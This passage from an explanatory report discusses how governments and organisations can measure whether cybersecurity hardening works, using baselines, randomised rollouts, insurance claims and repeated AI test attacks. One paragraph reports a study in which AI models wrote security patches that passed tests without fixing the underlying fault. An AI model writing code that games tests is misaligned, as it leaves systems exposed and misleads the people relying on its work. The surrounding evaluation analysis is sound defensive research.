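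The ministry also needs a baseline: how many systems each hospital exposes to the internet, how long it usually takes to install patches, and how many attacks it has had. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) compared organisations before and after changes made to their defences on known dates, and found that financial firms improved by only 4–9%. The most plausible reason it gives is that these firms were already well defended. Without a baseline, a reader might have concluded that the changes don't work for financial firms.

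Organizations need to record the cost of each measure separately, including staff time and any outages it causes. With only a single total, no one can tell whether a cheap measure produced most of the benefit.

Forecasts that name weak hospitals would help attackers, so the ministry may not want to publish them immediately. It could instead publish a hash of each forecast, a short code computed from the full text, as Anthropic does for each finding in its programme for reporting flaws. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but once the text is published, anyone can check that it produces the same code. The ministry would have to reveal all its forecasts later, because otherwise it could make several contradictory ones and show only the one that came true.

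Evaluations often start much too late. Cyber Essentials, a UK scheme that certifies that organisations have five basic security measures in place, began in 2014. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned an evaluation of its impact in July 2023.

### Activity, protection and harm

Security programmes usually publish what is easiest to count, which is how much work they have done.

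| Type of measure | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Flaws found, patches issued, staff trained | Can rise while systems stay open to attack |
| Protection | Patches installed, days exposed, success of authorised test attacks, time to recover | Real attackers may use other methods |
| Harm | Break-ins, money lost, operations cancelled | Serious cases are rare, and victims miss or hide others |

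Almost all the public data on Anthropic's programme measure activity. Anthropic (2026) reported on 2 November that its models had produced 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, and that maintainers had received 5,087 reports and released patches for 629. It called the number of confirmed flaws only "one proxy for impact", and the number of patches a more reliable but slower one.

Even these counts depend on definitions. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives 217 fixes rather than 629 because it counts the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Three of Anthropic's totals fell between October and November because the company had removed duplicates and withdrawn findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source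 part of the project. The counts omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly patch in their own products.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the findings were underwhelming. But attackers would also exploit few of these flaws if the programme had fixed important ones in time. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to compare them with similar flaws that nobody reported early.

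Counting patches can overstate a programme's progress, because a patch may not remove the flaw. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two AI models from the first half of 2026 write patches for six serious vulnerabilities. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the underlying fault.

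Measures of protection are better evidence of whether hardening worked. The security firm Bitsight measured how quickly organisations fixed the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. According to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?*, organisations fixed about 40% of the flaws by CISA's deadline, and federal agencies, which have to meet it, were 65% faster than other organisations. This suggests that deadlines speed up patching, though agencies may differ from companies in other ways.

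Faster patching may still come too late. CISA's *BOD 22-01* says that, of the flaws attackers exploit, 42% are first used on the day of disclosure and half are used within two days. An organisation that patched every such flaw two weeks after disclosure would be too late for at least half of them. It is unclear whether the directive's deadlines reduced harm. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Nurse, 2025) reviewed research on why organisations install patches and found little data on the effect of US government orders to do so.

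### Testing a random sample first

Before paying to check 5,000 systems, an organisation can check 200 chosen at random. If an AI model finds a way into six of them, the best estimate is that 3% of all the systems, or 150, are vulnerable. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be from about 55 to 320, but that range may be enough to decide whether a full search is worth its cost. The trial also shows how long repairs take and what they break.

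A sample can easily miss the few systems that matter most, so the organisation should check all of those separately. A sample is also a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) discusses a study of how 200 randomly chosen vulnerabilities would affect four imaginary firms. Of the 137 that applied to the firms, the Cyber Essentials measures fully or partly blocked 98.5%. The measures might stop a smaller share of real attacks, because attackers choose the flaws that work best and the study assumed that firms install patches promptly.

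### Drawing lots for who goes first

No government has enough engineers to help every hospital or town in the same month. If a government chooses the order by lottery, it can use those still waiting to estimate what would have happened to the others without help. It should never delay an urgent patch for the sake of an experiment, but it can stagger help that it couldn't give everyone at once.

Research on phishing, or deceptive emails sent by attackers, shows how much a comparison group matters. Many companies send staff fake phishing emails and give a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), the share of staff who fell for the emails dropped from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. The researchers credit the training with a 52% reduction, but they also note that about a quarter of staff were on leave in any given week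 that August.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. Employees were assigned to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that saw only an error page when they clicked. Training lowered the failure rate by only 2%. The wording of the email mattered far more, with some emails fooling 1–2% of staff and others more than 30%. A company that sent a hard-to-spot email in January and an easy one in August could therefore see a large improvement even if its training had no effect.

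A government could help some organisations patch early and others late. It would count successful break-ins per 1,000 systems in each group before the programme and again before the late group gets help.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched early | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| Patched late | 12 | 15 | +3 |

If the early group would otherwise have followed the same path as the late group, its rate would have risen to 15 per 1,000. Its actual rate was 9, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 6 per 1,000. Someone who looked only at the early group would have estimated a reduction of only 3.

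The estimate is also more reliable with more systems. With 1,000 systems in each group, chance alone would typically move it by about 7 in either direction, so a result of 6 would be weak evidence. With 10,000 in each group, chance would typically move it by only about 2, and the same result would be fairly convincing. These figures assume that break-ins are independent. If one attack can hit hundreds of systems, the government needs many more organisations to get a reliable answer.

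### What if the attackers just moved?

The estimate of 6 is too high if attackers switched from the early group to the late group. With equal groups, there were 24 compromises per 2,000 systems both before and after the programme, so it may have prevented none overall, even though the early group benefited. The estimate is also too high if attackers studied the patches and used what they learned to attack organisations that had not installed them. It could be too low if the early group's patches also protected the late group, for example by leaving attackers fewer hijacked computers to work from.

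The government can test for displacement by helping a different share of organisations in each region. Suppose it patches 80% of systems early in one region and 20% in another. If the threat simply grew everywhere, the unpatched systems should rise to about 15 per 1,000 in both. If attackers instead moved from patched systems to unpatched ones nearby, the results would differ:

| Share patched early | Unpatched systems if the threat grew | Unpatched systems if attackers moved |
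|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 per 1,000 | about 13 per 1,000 |
| 80% | 15 per 1,000 | 24 per 1,000 |

In the second region, attackers who leave the 800 patched systems have only 200 unpatched ones to move to, so the rate among those 200 rises much more. This test fails if attackers choose targets worldwide, because the displaced attacks could then hit systems anywhere.

Recent insurance data may show displacement. Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* found that the frequency of claims from mid-size and large businesses in Europe and the UK fell to a five-year low, while it rose sharply among small and medium-sized ones. That increase could also have come from a change in Chubb's mix of small customers, or from cheaper attacks that made small firms worth attacking for the first time.

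### What insurance claims show

When a security measure was not assigned at random, researchers can compare organisations that took it with similar ones that did not. Insurers have some of the best data for this, because a claim usually means that a firm lost money.

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 such studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities. The two measures most consistently associated with fewer incidents were installing patches quickly and reducing what attackers can reach, for example by closing unneeded connections. In a 2023 study by the insurance broker Marsh, firms that had hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. In another study, by the insurer Coalition, firms running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to make a claim.

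Hardly any of the studies in the review could show that a security measure caused the difference in outcomes, and none was a randomised trial. In one result, firms that required a second proof of identity at login paid the ransom in 69% of ransomware attacks, compared with 81% for firms that did not. A login check has no obvious effect on whether a firm can restore its files afterwards, so the firms with the check were probably better run in general. That would also make the check look better at preventing attacks than it is. The opposite can happen with banks, which invest heavily in security but attract so many attackers that their defences may look useless.

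Results for the same login check can also depend on what researchers count. Microsoft found that it cut the risk to an individual account by 99%, but of the 11 measures in Marsh's study, it had the weakest link with fewer claims. Firms may have left some accounts without it, or Marsh's larger clients may have faced more skilled attackers.

Marsh repeated its study in 2025 with thousands of organisations. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share with a target time for installing critical patches had risen from 53% to 89% in two years. Organisations with a target may not meet it, but Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that firms that patched more often also had better outcomes.

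The 2025 study also looked at how fully firms used a measure, which is more informative than whether they had it. For software that detects and blocks suspicious activity, each additional 25% of computers covered was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach (Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*). This makes it more plausible that the software itself reduces breaches, but the firms assessed their own defences, and those that cover more computers are probably more careful in other ways too.

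Officials sometimes claim more than insurance data can support. *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech marking the scheme's anniversary, said the government could "now prove" that Cyber Essentials works, because certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. But firms that choose certification may already be safer. Suppose 100 in 1,000 uncertified firms make a claim, and eight in 1,000 certified ones. If the certified firms would have made 25 claims per 1,000 without the scheme, it reduced their claims by 68%, not 92%. Self-selection could explain the whole gap only if they would have made just eight claims per 1,000 without it, which seems unlikely, so the scheme probably does some good.

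Woods and Seymour also warn that companies are unlikely to publish studies showing that their products don't work. They find it reassuring that the best-supported measures are ones an organisation's own staff can take using free advice.

### Attacking the same system twice

An organisation can have an AI model attack a copy of its network before and after hardening. This gives an answer in days, without waiting for a real attack. Both tests need the same version of the model, the same tools and instructions, and the same number of attempts, because a drop in the success rate from 40% to 10% means little if the second test had half the budget.

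The main risk is that staff fix only the flaws the first test found. They can check for this by testing again with a second model that they have not used before. If the first model's attack success rate falls from 40% to 10% but the second model's falls only from 45% to 38%, staff have mostly fixed flaws that the first model had already found.

Something similar happened to radare2, a free tool for analysing programs that one person maintains as a hobby. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that the maintainer had fixed all the bugs found through early access to OpenAI's Daybreak programme. In October 2026 Anthropic's scanner sent 372 more reports, and pancake found no false positives among them. This shows that a clean result from one search proves little. It doesn't show that one company's model is better, because the two searches also used different tools and instructions and took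 place months apart.

Test attacks also need to cover the organisation's staff and recovery plan. A hospital might fail to keep the attacker out in both tests but cut the time needed to restore patient records from nine days to one. A test that recorded only break-ins would miss this improvement.

### Reports of near misses

Disasters are too rare to show quickly whether a defence works, but near misses are more common. A near miss is an attack that gets past some defences before someone stops it. If organisations had to report near misses, investigators could learn which defence stopped each attack and how long the intruder had been inside. Woods and Seymour want governments to publish cleaned-up data on attacks, and suggest that a 2022 US incident-reporting law could supply it.

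The number of reports would be a poor measure of the threat. A firm that installs better monitoring may report 30 intrusions instead of 10 because it now notices more of them, and a firm with no monitoring will report none. Investigators could reduce this problem by comparing only firms with similar monitoring. Firms may also stay silent to avoid embarrassment, as many did after Y2K, unless the law protects them from punishment for what they report.

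### Misreading a quiet year or a bad one

A fall in reported attacks may mean only that people noticed fewer of them. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) found that the share of UK businesses reporting a breach or attack fell from 50% to 43% in a year, mainly because fewer micro and small businesses identified phishing. Those businesses may have received fewer phishing emails, or the emails may have become harder to recognise.

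Insurance data for 2025 also support opposite conclusions. Claims from Marsh's clients in the US and Canada fell by 29%, which Marsh attributed partly to better security (Lerner's *Cyber claims frequency falls 29% in US, Canada in 2025* (2026)). They began to rise again late in the year. At Coalition, the claims rate rose by 3% but the average loss fell by 19% (Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026)), so losses per customer fell by about 17% (1.03 × 0.81 ≈ 0.83). A hardening programme that began in January 2025 could have looked like a success or a failure, depending on which insurer its managers cited and whether they counted claims or money.

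When catastrophic attacks are rare, a year without one is very weak evidence that hardening worked. Suppose a hardening programme would, if it worked, halve the yearly chance of such an attack from 10% to 5%. A year without one is then 95% likely if the programme works and 90% likely if it has no effect. Ten such years in a row are 60% likely if it works and 35% likely if it has no effect, a ratio of only about 1.7. Test attacks and recovery drills can give useful evidence much sooner.

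A bad year can also mislead, because it might have been worse without hardening. In *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), Coalition says that businesses are twice as likely to have an incident as five years ago, and concludes that more security tools and spending have not made them safer. But without the extra spending, the risk might have tripled. Coalition also has a commercial interest in its conclusion, because it sells insurance that includes security services as an alternative to buying more tools.
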